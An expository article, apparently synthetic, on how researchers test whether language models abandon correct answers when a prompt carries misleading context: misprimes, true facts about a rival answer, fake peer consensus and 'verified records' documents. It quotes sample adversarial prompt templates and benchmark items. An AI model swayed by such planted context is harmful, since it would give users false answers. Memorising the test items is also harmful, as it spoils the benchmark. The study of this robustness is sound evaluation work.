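# Misleading entities and misleading neighbour facts as interfering context in tests of language model knowledge

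## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that continues a given text one piece, or token, at a time. Training on a very large body of writing sets its internal numbers, called weights, which come to hold many facts. Researchers have long measured this knowledge by asking factual questions. One family of tests checks whether the model still answers correctly when the surrounding text is about a plausible wrong answer. Researchers choose this rival answer, put correct facts about it before the question, and see whether the model now names it instead of the right answer.

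Take the question "Who wrote the *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, published in 1687?" The answer is Isaac Newton. A researcher can put the question to a model in several ways:

- alone, with nothing before it;
- after some true sentences about Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz: he came from Leipzig, he designed a calculating machine that could multiply, he worked for the court of Hanover, he introduced the integral sign;
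- after the false sentence "Leibniz wrote the *Principia*."

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Newton and Leibniz to illustrate a right answer and its misleading rival. The question matters as much as the pair. "Who invented calculus?" would be a poor test because historians credit both men. "Who wrote the *Principia*?" would be a better one because Newton was its only author, and true statements about Leibniz don't change that.

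### What a model can answer without help

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it responds. The context is the part of the prompt that surrounds the question, such as the sentences about Leibniz. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its weights (also called parameters) with no helpful text in the prompt.

Context such as the Leibniz sentences does not change a model's weights, so a wrong answer given with context does not prove that the model lacks the fact. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as part of a model's parametric knowledge if at least one wording of the question gets the model to state it correctly. It calls the fact "prompt-agnostic" if every wording the researchers try succeeds, and "prompt-sensitive" if some fail. A fact that the model states correctly without context but gets wrong with misleading context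 is therefore prompt-sensitive.

Before testing for interference, researchers must check that the model knows the answer. If it wrongly names Leibniz without any context, sentences about Leibniz can't explain the error. Researchers do this check in different ways. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, first ask each question without context and record the model's own answer to see later whether it changes. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, require correct answers to two independent wordings of the question before they apply any pressure.

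Even then, a single correct answer is weak evidence. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. If a model gives Newton a 70% chance and Leibniz 30%, it will probably name Newton the first time it is asked. When the question is asked again with some text in front, the model may name Leibniz by chance and not because of the added text.

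Xu and colleagues deal with this by drawing 30 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Self-consistency is the share of these samples that give the same answer, so if 27 of the 30 answer "Newton", the self-consistency is 0.9. The term comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), where it named a method for getting better answers to reasoning problems. The method samples many worked solutions and takes the majority answer, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree with one another more often than faulty ones do. Other researchers then used the degree of agreement as a measure of the model's confidence.

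A model can give the same wrong answer every time, such as Leibniz. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in every sample. They draw fifteen samples and also compare them with the model's single likeliest response. For their main tests, Xu and colleagues therefore keep only questions that the model answers correctly 30 times out of 30. This is a far stricter standard than one correct reply, though a model that errs one time in ten would still meet it about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30).

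The reason to look beyond it is a pilot study by Xu and colleagues, in which accuracy on questions with this perfect record fell from 100% to 33.8% after invented "peers" unanimously gave a false answer. The peers' messages worked like the false sentence about Leibniz. The pilot did not test whether true sentences about Leibniz can also dislodge a well-known answer.

### The right answer, its rival and the facts around each

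The target question is the factual question being tested, and the target entity is its correct answer, here Newton. Neighbour facts are correct facts about the target entity other than the one being tested, such as that Newton came from Lincolnshire, held a chair at Cambridge, and ran the Royal Mint.

Leibniz is the misleading entity, a plausible wrong answer close in kind to the right one. Misleading neighbour facts are correct facts about the misleading entity, such as that Leibniz came from Leipzig. "Misleading" describes their role in the prompt, not their accuracy.

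Researchers also use the two sets of facts differently. They ask about each neighbour fact in a separate question to measure how much the model knows about facts related to the answer. They put the misleading neighbour facts in the prompt, before the target question, as interference.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) includes instructions for writing wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which can also be used to judge whether a rival is plausible. The wrong option must share the type, category and granularity of the right one, so a person is paired with other people and a city with other cities. It may also have a similar name or a related theme, or be something famous that the general topic brings to mind. Leibniz meets most of these criteria as a rival to Newton, since he was a mathematician of the same period and is nearly as famous. Paris does not, and a model is unlikely to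 give a city as the answer to a "Who" question.

The test is harder to design when the rival is close to the right answer, because a true fact about the rival is then more likely to bear on the question. For example, "Leibniz published a paper on calculus in 1684" is irrelevant to the question about the *Principia*, but it would be evidence if the question were "Who invented calculus?"

### Three sorts of interfering text

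Interfering text can be true or false, and it may or may not be about the subject of the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties in terms of scope, which is the entity, time or place that determines a question's answer. Each statement in the context pairs a scope with a value. The statement is true if the value is correct for that scope, and it applies to the question only if its scope is the same as the question's.

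One of their examples is California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. A statement that correctly gives the 2016 wage is true but does not apply to that date, while one that presents the 2016 wage as the 2015 wage applies but is false. Both statements give the model the same wrong number.

Conflicting context is text that states or directly implies a false answer to the target question. Out-of-scope context, which includes misleading neighbour facts, is a true statement about a different entity, time or place from the one in the question. Unrelated text has no connection with the question or with any likely answer. An early study of irrelevant text, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used school arithmetic problems with added information that was not needed to solve them.

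| Sentence placed before the question | Sort of text | True? | Says who wrote the *Principia*? | Names a rival answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leibniz wrote the *Principia*." | Conflicting | No | Yes, wrongly | Yes |
| "Leibniz came from Leipzig." | Out-of-scope | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." | Unrelated | Yes | No | No |

The sentence about Leipzig is unusual because it doesn't answer the question and only introduces a name that is a believable wrong answer. The sentence is accurate, so a fact-checker would pass it. It also doesn't contradict the correct answer, so a search for conflicts between the context and the model's own knowledge wouldn't flag it.

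Out-of-scope statements vary in how closely they resemble an answer. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) asks which country the first wife of the Iranian writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. She was Swiss, but the context truthfully reports his later marriage, in 1931, to a German student. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born with a passage that gives the birth date of his son Robert. Both contexts contain a value of the right kind, a nationality or a date, that a careless reader could copy as the answer. The sentence about Leipzig contains no such value, so a model would have to supply the whole false step to "Leibniz wrote the *Principia*" itself. Results from one design may not carry over to the other, although both use only true statements about something else.

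Papers use different terms for these kinds of context, and "irrelevant" is the most confusing. Wu and colleagues count a text as relevant if it leads to a definite answer, right or wrong, so the false sentence about Leibniz is relevant and the true ones are irrelevant. They grade irrelevant text as unrelated, partially related or related to the question. The related grade includes fictional anecdotes written by a model, so text they call irrelevant can be false. The *Knowledge Boundary* survey divides misleading context only into untruthful and irrelevant, which puts the true sentences about Leibniz in the same category as the text about the Danube.

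### When an answer ought to change

A changed answer matters most when a model's prompt contains text that nobody chose to fit the exact question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A search about Newton's *Principia* could easily return an article on Leibniz, who worked in the same period and field and quarrelled with Newton publicly. The same thing can happen when several models work on a task together and receive one another's messages. One model might summarise Leibniz's career for its part of the task, and another might then have to answer a question about Newton with that summary in its prompt. A filter for false statements would not remove the article or the summary if they were accurate.

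A model should not always keep its original answer, however. People add retrieved documents to prompts because a model's weights may be wrong or out of date. If the weights hold a mistake and the document is correct, the model should change its answer. It should also change its answer when a fact has changed, so Xu and colleagues leave out facts that change with time. Where a source question asked who runs a company, they rewrite it to ask who ran it in a particular year, so that newer information cannot justify a different answer. The same concern appears in research on conversation, where Dutta and colleagues point to benchmarks such as DuET-PD and SycoBench-600 that check whether models accept correct suggestions as well as whether they resist misleading ones. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on resisting misleading suggestions but fail to accept correct ones.

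This makes it hard to judge whether a model is right to change its answer when the context conflicts with it. The model has its stored answer and a document that attributes the *Principia* to Leibniz, and often no third source. Trusting the document is a mistake here, but the same tendency would help on a question where the stored answer was wrong. How much the model should trust a document depends on where the document comes from, how many others agree with it, and how reliable the model's memory is on that subject.

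True facts about another entity take this excuse away, and the rule for updating on evidence shows why. Write *N* for "Newton wrote the *Principia*" and *L* for the sentences about Leibniz. Then

$$\frac{P(N \mid L)}{P(\text{not } N \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid N)}{P(L \mid \text{not } N)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not } N)}.$$

The left side is the odds on Newton after reading the sentences, and the last fraction is the odds before. The sentences can shift the odds only if they are more likely to be true in one case than in the other. Leibniz came from Leipzig whoever wrote the book, so the middle fraction is 1, and a reader should be exactly as sure of Newton after reading the sentences as before.

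One can object that people seldom mention Leibniz just before a question for no reason, so a listener may fairly take the mention as a hint. The evidence would then include the fact that somebody chose to mention him, and the middle fraction may fall a little below 1. A test's wording can strengthen that impression. Shafiei and colleagues, for instance, introduce their true but off-target statements with "Here is a piece of information", which suggests that the information is there to be used. The objection has some force for a model that was uncertain between the two men. It has much less for a model that named Newton in 30 out of 30 samples, and less still in a retrieval system, where a passage about Leibniz is in the prompt because it resembles the question and nobody meant it as a hint.

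## Earlier experiments with a single misleading cue, 2020 to 2024

Researchers tried putting a single misleading word into the prompt before they tried whole sentences about a rival. The earliest tests used BERT, a Google model from 2018. Its larger version, BERT-large, has 340 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. BERT fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap, so researchers turned factual questions into sentences with a blank, such as "Platonism is named after ____", and checked whether its top prediction was correct.

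### A word before the blank

In psychology, priming is the influence of one stimulus on the response to the next. For example, people who have just seen "dog" may be quicker to think of "wolf". Kassner and Schütze (2019) tried to mislead BERT in this way in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, which appeared at a conference in 2020. They put a wrong answer, which they called a misprime, and a question mark in front of the sentence, as in "Cicero? Platonism is named after ____". BERT-large filled the blank with "Plato" in the original sentence, but with "Cicero" when the misprime was added.

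A misprime only mentions a name. It makes no claim, so it is neither conflicting context nor a true fact about something else. Kassner and Schütze tested only facts that BERT-large had completed correctly without a misprime, so accuracy started at 100%. They chose the misprimes in several ways. The results below are for their largest group, 7,034 facts in which many subjects can share an answer, as many cities share a country.

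| How they chose the misprime | Example before "Munich is located in ____" | Fall from 100%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | "Dinosaurs?" | 22.1 |
| A correct answer to another question of the same type | "Somalia?" | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly for this blank | "Prussia?" | 59.9 |
| The same, with 20 short neutral sentences after it | "Prussia?", then "Good to know." and so on | 41.2 |

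Even a random word lowered accuracy by 22 points, so some of the drop came from the odd opening rather than the rival. The rest came from the choice of word. A rival that BERT already ranked fairly highly lowered accuracy nearly three times as much as a random word, and 20 sentences of padding removed only about a third of the effect. On a smaller set of 386 birthplaces, the highly ranked rivals lowered accuracy by 99.5 points, leaving almost no correct answers.

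These falls look less dramatic beside the probabilities that Kassner and Schütze print for some of their examples. If their figures are natural logarithms, BERT gave Moscow about 30% and Kiev about 20% as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, which counted as a correct answer because Moscow came first. Adding "Kiev?" in front raised Kiev to nearly 100% and cut Moscow to 0.2%. BERT gave a much higher probability, about 90%, to "dog" as the type of animal a beagle is. Adding "Pigeon?" cut "dog" to 27% and raised "pigeon" to 25%, so "dog" remained the top answer. The initial probability was not the only factor, since "religious" remained the top description of the Quran despite starting at only 37%. Still, many of the lost answers were probably closer to guesses than to firmly stored facts.

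Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT relies mainly on matching the current text to similar text rather than on learned knowledge. They also gave a more natural example, "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ____", in which BERT chose Antioch instead of Jerusalem. The wrong answer comes from a description of Tancred that belongs in the sentence, not from a stray word added to it.

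A comparison with no added word can't separate the effect of a related word from the effect of adding any word. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, therefore always compared a related word with an unrelated one. They put "airplane" or "table" before "I want to become a ____" and looked at the probability of "pilot". Their measure, facilitation, is equivalent to

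$$F = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{related word, sentence})}{P(\text{target} \mid \text{unrelated word, sentence})}.$$

A positive value means that the related word helped more. The test used 2,112 sets of words, each with sentences that ranged from leaving the answer very open to nearly determining it. The related word helped most in the open sentences. In sentences that already pointed strongly to one answer, the related word often made the right word less likely than the unrelated word did. The related words were associates of the correct answer rather than rivals to it, so closeness in meaning can distract a model even when the added word doesn't support a wrong answer.

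### From a word to a passage

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, used a method closer to the design that has true sentences about Leibniz. For each question, they took a Wikipedia passage that belonged to another question of the same type with a different answer. A question about one person's birthplace might follow a passage about where somebody else was born. Such out-of-scope context contains a plausible wrong answer, even though the passage can be entirely accurate.

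BERT-large's average accuracy barely changed, from 30.5% to 30.0%, when the researchers marked the passage and the question as two separate segments. When they joined the two without marking them, accuracy fell by 12.4 points, a relative loss of 40.7%.

Petroni and colleagues trace the difference to BERT's training, in which it had to judge whether one segment followed another in the source text. BERT classed only 10% to 14% of the mismatched pairs as continuous, compared with roughly 90% of the pairs whose passage came from a search engine. They hypothesize that the model learned to make little use of a segment that doesn't seem to belong. RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT trained without this task, was more vulnerable and gained much less from the separation.

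The half-point fall also combines losses and gains. On the largest part of the test, the mismatched passage changed 3.7% of answers from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right. BERT originally had only about a third of the answers right, so it lost roughly one in nine of its correct answers.

Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, instead put distracting text between a fact the model needed and the blank it had to fill. For instance, a text might state that one person lives in France and then that another lives in Indonesia, followed by a sentence whose completion depends on where the first person lives. The distractors confused the models they tested, which were especially susceptible to word position and similarity in meaning.

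This test measures whether a model can retain something it has just read, so a model could fail it and still know that Newton wrote the *Principia*. Resemblance plays a part in both this test and the misprime test, where it distinguishes "Prussia?" from "Dinosaurs?".

### Twelve models and one wrong country

By 2023 researchers could repeat the misprime test on much larger models that answer ordinary questions. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023) tested twelve downloadable models with between 560 million and 30 billion parameters. All date from 2022 or 2023 and are now several generations old. The researchers asked each model which country each of 931 places is in. They put each question three ways: alone, after the name of the right country, and after the name of another country. When asked "England. Which country is the location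 of Cunter?", one model answered "England", although Cunter is in Switzerland.

The table gives six of the twelve. Its last column is the accuracy drop, the fall as a share of the accuracy without context.

| Model | Question alone | After the right country | After another country | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-30b-instruct | 87.72% | 99.46% | 47.78% | 46% |
| WizardLM-13b | 85.61% | 55.75% | 47.09% | 45% |
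| Vicuna-13b | 78.15% | 90.76% | 44.58% | 43% |
| Vicuna-7b | 73.25% | 99.67% | 16.71% | 77% |
| Flan-UL2 | 33.44% | 47.58% | 33.19% | 1% |
| BLOOMZ-560m | 25.91% | 66.17% | 14.50% | 44% |

All twelve models did worse after the wrong country, although Flan-UL2 lost only a quarter of a point. That small loss does not show that Flan-UL2 is resistant, because a model that gets two thirds of the questions wrong without any interference has few correct answers to lose. Its score stays the same when the wrong country changes one wrong answer to another, and any wrong answers that become right offset losses elsewhere. If a model has 33 of 100 answers right, then loses ten of them after the wrong country and gains ten others, its accuracy is still 33%, even though it now gets nearly a third of the questions it had answered correctly wrong.

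Relative drops in accuracy solve part of this problem. BLOOMZ-560m lost only 11 points and Vicuna-13b lost 34, but the two drops are almost identical relative to each model's initial accuracy. Relative drops still don't show when newly wrong answers are offset by newly correct ones. Detecting this requires tracking the questions that the model first answered correctly, but Wang, Haddow and colleagues averaged over all 931 questions.

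A low starting score can also have causes other than missing knowledge. Flan-UL2 reached only 47.58% even when the prompt began with the right answer, perhaps because of the form of the prompt or of its replies. WizardLM-13b lost 30 points when the prompt began with the right country, so some of the 39 points it lost after a wrong name may have nothing to do with the name being wrong. Kassner and Schütze's random words would have been a useful control here.

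The main purpose of the study was a score called MONITOR, which uses probabilities as well as final answers. One of its components measures interference. Leaving aside an average over the pieces of a multi-token answer, it is

$$\text{IRD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{right answer in front}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{rival } m \text{ in front})\right|,$$

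where *M* is the number of rivals. The score can register a weakened answer before the model switches. Asked for the official language of Haiti after the word "Irish", both BLOOMZ-3b and Vicuna-7b still answered "French" (Haitian Creole is official too). But BLOOMZ-3b gave "French" a probability of 0.41, against 0.76 when the prompt began with "French", and for Vicuna-7b the figures were 0.62 and 0.93. An accuracy count would record no interference in either case. The weakness of the measure is its reference point. It compares the misled answer with an assisted one, not with what the model would say on its own, so a large value can mean that the rival did harm or that the hint did a lot of good.

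### Degrees of relatedness

A search engine is unlikely to return a country's name alone as context for a question. Wu and colleagues built longer texts that a retrieval system might plausibly return, and graded them by how closely they related to the question. Their running example asks in what city the basketball player Julius Erving was born, with Baltimore as the rival answer.

The unrelated text was a Wikipedia passage about another person, Charles Joseph Bonaparte, and his Baltimore house. The partially related text combined a passage about Erving that left out his birthplace with a general introduction to Baltimore. For the related text, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote three paragraphs linking Erving to Baltimore. One said he played a memorable game there, one said he had something in common with Bonaparte, who was born there, and one told an invented anecdote linking the two men. The model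 was told not to state or imply whether Erving was born in Baltimore. The main test used the paragraph that a retrieval program scored as most similar to the question.

The models then chose between their own earlier answer, the rival answer and "I'm not sure". The misrepresentation ratio is how often a model switched to the rival, and the uncertainty ratio is how often it chose "I'm not sure". Wu and colleagues tested four models from 2022 and 2023, all long superseded. The table gives their results on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, for unrelated, partially related and related text, in that order. The last column, calculated here from their figures, gives the rival's share of the replies that named an answer.

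| Model | Chose the rival (%) | "I'm not sure" (%) | Rival's share of definite answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2, 8.5, 15.0 | 9.0, 15.3, 9.2 | 9, 10, 17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5, 10.0, 22.5 | 72.3, 59.2, 28.3 | 20, 25, 31 |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3, 5.9, 10.3 | 74.2, 58.8, 45.3 | 21, 14, 19 |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2, 85.1, 83.5 | 5.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 76, 86, 84 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that closely related text misleads models more than unrelated text does, and the second column supports this. The ratio quadrupled for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but much of that rise came from the model giving definite answers more often, which left more room for wrong answers as well as right ones. Given unrelated text, it gave no definite answer to 72% of questions. In 57 of the 73 such replies that the researchers sampled, the reason given was that the supplied information had no details about the question. Among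 definite answers, the rival's share rose from 20% to 31%, a much smaller increase, and for Gemini Pro it did not rise. This comparison is also imperfect, because the models answered different questions under each grade of text.

The list of options was itself a cue, since it named Baltimore a second time. In a harder version with three related texts and one passage giving the model's own account, Llama2-7B switched to the rival answer on 42.4% of PopQA questions when it was given options and on 14.1% when it answered freely. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 5.5% and 2.7%. Adding related texts did more harm on PopQA, where going from one to three raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratio from 22.5% to 27.4%, but not on a second set of questions, where the ratio stayed at about 12%.

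### What the designs left out

In this study, Wu and colleagues checked that a model's "own answer" was consistent, but did not require it to be correct. One model's stored answer for the founder of Åkerö Castle in Sweden was Axel Oxenstierna, when the correct answer was Carl Gustaf Tessin. If a misleading cue changes Oxenstierna to another wrong name, the model has not lost a correct fact. Kassner and Schütze did require a correct answer, but a word with a 30% probability could qualify. These experiments therefore don't show how often interference overturns a fact that a model gets right every time.

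These experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when several true facts about one rival accumulate in a prompt. The misprimes and the country names appeared without any facts about them. Wu and colleagues supplied several irrelevant texts at once, up to five in one test, but most of them linked the rival to the subject of the question, and some of those links were fictional. A text about Erving's "lasting connection" with Baltimore is closer to a false hint than a statement that Baltimore is the largest city in Maryland.

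These studies also never replaced the related paragraph with one of similar length and style falsely stating that Erving was born in Baltimore. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the 22.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo is close to the figure a false paragraph would produce or only a small fraction of it. Later experiments pair true and false contexts for this reason.

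## How the misleading facts are made and placed in the prompt

In January 2026, Xu and colleagues released a test that fills two of these gaps, and they later published it at ACL, a major language processing conference. The main version uses only questions that a model answers correctly every time and can put several true facts about one rival into the prompt.

### The 2,000 questions

The questions come from three existing sets. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, contains short factual questions written to be hard for the company's models of the time. HotpotQA contains questions that often require two or more facts, and SciQ contains science questions. Xu and colleagues took only the "easy" questions from HotpotQA, to test recall of a single fact. A language model sorted the questions by subject, and the researchers kept 500 in each of four domains: natural science, arts and culture, social sciences,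 and sports.

Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, rewrote the questions so that each had one fixed answer. It replaced vague words such as "it" with names and added dates to questions whose answers change. A rewritten question was kept only if the model gave a confidence above 0.7 that the original answer was still correct.

The source questions have some faults. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA and estimated that about 3% of its questions have errors, most often because of ambiguous wording, contradictory sources or a second right answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that SimpleQA has wrong reference answers and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

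Wrong reference answers probably do little harm here. A model will seldom match a wrong reference answer 30 times out of 30, so most of these questions drop out before the main test. Questions with two right answers are more of a problem. Wei and colleagues give the example of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which appeared at an exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. If the reference answer is 2014, 2015 looks like a good misleading answer, but a model that switches to it hasn't made a mistake.

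It is also unclear how the method works when the answer is not a person, place or thing. Dates make up 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers and numbers another 15.3%. Facts about Leibniz are easy to collect, but it is harder to say what would count as a neighbour fact about 23 October 2018, when a Carrie Underwood album was certified Gold. Xu and colleagues describe one procedure for all answers and don't report how many of their 2,000 answers are dates or numbers.

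### Writing and checking the neighbour facts

The researchers gave each target question and its correct answer to a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and asked for nine neighbour questions, three of each type in the table below. The Newton and Leibniz questions are illustrations and do not come from the dataset.

| Type | What it asks | With Newton as the answer | With Leibniz as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
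| Attribute ("entity prerequisite") | Whether the entity has some property; yes or no | Did Isaac Newton hold a chair at Cambridge? | Did Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz come from Leipzig? |
| Implication ("logical implication") | Whether something holds that must be true if this entity is the answer; yes or no | Was Isaac Newton alive in 1687? | Was Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz alive in 1687? |
| Multiple choice ("thematic association") | Which of several similar entities fits a description | Who ran the Royal Mint: Robert Hooke, Isaac Newton or Christiaan Huygens? | Who worked for the court of Hanover: Christiaan Huygens, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz or Isaac Newton? |

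The instructions forbid pronouns and general descriptions such as "the author" in neighbour questions, because the researchers later ask the tested model each one in a separate prompt, where "Did he run the Royal Mint?" would have no answer. A neighbour question also must not just reword the target question, because the two would then test the same fact.

The candidates then went through four checks:

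1. A model checked the format, the use of explicit names, and whether the question differed from the target question.
2. A "blind solver", a separate instance of a model, answered the neighbour question without seeing the target question or the reasoning behind the expected answer. The candidate survived only if the two answers matched.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the facts with web search.
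4. Three human experts judged whether the question had a definite answer, had a real connection with the entity and read naturally. At least two had to approve it.

The blind solver is a weak check on its own, because a solver that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no questions right. It may also share the generator's mistakes. The web search and the experts make up for some of these weaknesses. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did not report how they recruited or paid the experts, as they acknowledge in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the conference paper.

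After these checks, each question had an average of 7.84 neighbour facts. Xu and colleagues use these facts to calculate the Neighbour-Consistency Belief score, which combines a model's accuracy on the target question with its accuracy on the neighbour questions. The score does not use the facts about the rival.

### Running the pipeline again for the rival

Xu and colleagues first generate a misleading entity that is close in meaning to the right answer. They then run the same generator with the same target question, but enter the misleading entity as the "correct answer". In the running example, the generator receives "Who wrote the *Principia*?" with "Leibniz" and writes questions about Leibniz.

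Starting from a false answer could easily produce false facts. A generator given Leibniz as the author might write the question "Did Leibniz publish a book on gravitation in 1687?" with "yes" as the expected answer. The blind solver should catch this, because it receives the question without the false answer and will probably answer "no". The two answers then don't match, so the candidate is discarded. "Did Leibniz come from Leipzig?" passes because the expected answer is true whoever wrote the book.

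It is less certain that the web search and the experts checked the facts about rivals too. Xu and colleagues write that they reused the "exact same" pipeline, but the section they refer to covers only the generator, the format check and the blind solver. In the published code, the neighbour facts are in a file with "annotated" and "verified" in its name, while the misleading facts are in a separate file with neither word. This is weak evidence that the misleading facts went through only those three steps.

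Questions also have fewer misleading neighbour facts than ordinary ones, with an average of 4.88 overall and between 4.84 and 4.96 in each domain. Averages just below five suggest that the researchers asked for five facts or kept at most five. If they had again asked for nine candidates, the averages would probably vary more across domains, as they do for ordinary neighbour facts (7.57 to 8.30).

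The pipeline also affects which kinds of true facts end up in the prompt. An implication question asks about something that must be true if the entity is the answer, so the second run tends to find ways the rival fits the target question. "Leibniz was alive in 1687" is true and doesn't establish who wrote the *Principia*, but it removes one possible reason to rule Leibniz out, which could matter a little to a reader who was unsure of the answer.

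### The four conditions

The interfering text appears to come either from other AI systems, which Xu and colleagues call peers, or from a document. Each kind has a version they call "conflict" and one they call "misleading".

| Apparent origin | Version | Text placed before the question | True? | Answers the target question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Conflict | The misleading entity, given as the answer | No | Yes, wrongly |
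| Peers | Misleading | Misleading neighbour facts | Yes | No |
| Document | Conflict | Neighbour facts about the right answer, with the rival's name swapped in | Usually not | Usually not |
| Document | Misleading | Misleading neighbour facts | Yes | No |

Filling in the published templates for the Newton question gives the following prompts, in shortened wording:

- Peers, conflict: "You are the last participant in a group fact-checking task. Three other AI systems have answered. Give your own best answer based on your training. Question: Who wrote the *Principia*? Others' answers: Leibniz; Leibniz; Leibniz. Your answer:"
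- Peers, misleading: "Read the earlier participants' answers, then answer the final question yourself. Previous answers: Did Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz come from Leipzig? Yes. Now answer the original question: Who wrote the *Principia*? Your answer:"
- Document, conflict: "You may have heard widely repeated claims: Isaac Newton ran the Royal Mint. However, verified records state: Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz ran the Royal Mint. Question: Who wrote the *Principia*? Answer:"
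- Document, misleading: "According to a biography in the journal *Nature* and verified documents, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz came from Leipzig. These documents describe contributions to the field in detail. Question: Who wrote the *Principia*? Answer:"

In one "conflict" prompt, the peers give a false answer to the target question, so their messages are conflicting context in the usual sense. In the other, the document makes a false claim about who ran the Royal Mint, which leaves open who wrote the *Principia*. Some swaps come closer to a false answer. For example, replacing Newton with Leibniz in "Newton set out his law of gravitation in a book of 1687" would strongly imply that Leibniz wrote the *Principia*. In general, though, a model could treat everything in the document as true and still answer "Newton".

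The instructions differ too. The peer templates ask the model for its own answer, and the conflict version tells it to rely on its training, while the document templates only place the text before the question. A difference between the peer and document results could therefore come from the instructions rather than the kind of source.

All four conditions also lack a neutral control like Kassner and Schütze's random words. In such a control, a peer or a document could state that the Danube flows into the Black Sea.

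### The number of peers and the credibility of the source

The peer conditions borrow from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else in a group give it. Xu and colleagues increase the amount of interference from one item to ten, and their main table of results uses one item. In a separate series, they vary how many peers are wrong, from none to all. In one configuration, five peers give the misleading entity and one gives the right answer. The researchers move that one peer through all six positions to check whether the order matters.

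The document conditions draw on research into how far people trust different sources. There are three levels of credibility:

- Low: an anonymous user on a conspiracy forum, who calls the information "the key truth" but provides no sources.
- Medium: a popular technology blog, which discusses the effect of "this figure/event" on the industry.
- High: a biography in *Nature*, backed by "verified documents".

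In the main text, Xu and colleagues describe the low level as "Media/Friends" rather than a conspiracy forum. All three published templates have a slot for misleading neighbour facts. The document conflict template uses fixed wording about "verified records", with no low or medium version.

Attributing a true statement to a more credible source gives a model no better reason to answer the question wrongly. A forum post may be poor evidence that Leibniz came from Leipzig, but a model that has already learned this fact doesn't need the evidence, and citing *Nature* instead wouldn't make Leibniz a more plausible author of the *Principia*. The templates may still have different effects because they make the facts seem more or less relevant. The words "contributions to the field" suggest a connection between Leibniz and the next question, much as "the key truth" does in the forum template.

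### Unclear points in the description

The most important uncertainty is whether the peers' misleading facts are true. Xu and colleagues call them factually correct in the main text, but a note above the template describes "misleading neighbor questions (with incorrect answers)" and refers to "related misinformation". Read literally, the note means that a peer would make a false statement about something other than the target question, such as denying that Leibniz came from Leipzig.

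The published examples support the main text over the note. In one, the target question is which queen founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV in 1859. The right answer is Queen Emma, and the context contains a question about whether Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, with the correct reply "Yes". Another example, from a document prompt, states that the song "Kelly Watch the Stars" did not win a particular Grammy award. Statements like these are true and follow from how the pipeline works. The note may use "incorrect" to mean that the facts concern the wrong entity.

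The document conflict condition raises the opposite doubt, since some of its supposedly false statements may be true. The template first presents true claims about the right answer as things "you may have heard", then contrasts them with altered claims. A model writes the altered claims by replacing one name with another and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The instructions don't require the new sentence to be false. One of their examples changes "Paris" to "Athens" in "The 1896 Summer Olympics occurred in Paris", which makes the sentence true, since those Games were held in Athens.

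The same thing seems to have happened in a published test item that asks where in Waldo County, Maine, a railroad line began. The right answer is Belfast. The context gives "Belfast is located in Waldo County" as a common claim and "Burnham Junction is located in Waldo County" as the verified record. Both are true, since Burnham is in the same county, but the word "However" makes them look incompatible. Xu and colleagues label this item as conflict, but its content is closer to a misleading neighbour fact.

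The target question in this item is also worded differently with and without context. Without context, it describes a line "from Belfast to Burnham Junction" and asks in which city the line originated, which nearly gives away the answer. With context, it leaves out the route and only asks from what city the line ran. The wording changes in all three of the failures that Xu and colleagues print in full. If it also changed in the main experiment, the harder wording could have caused some of the errors attributed to the interfering text.

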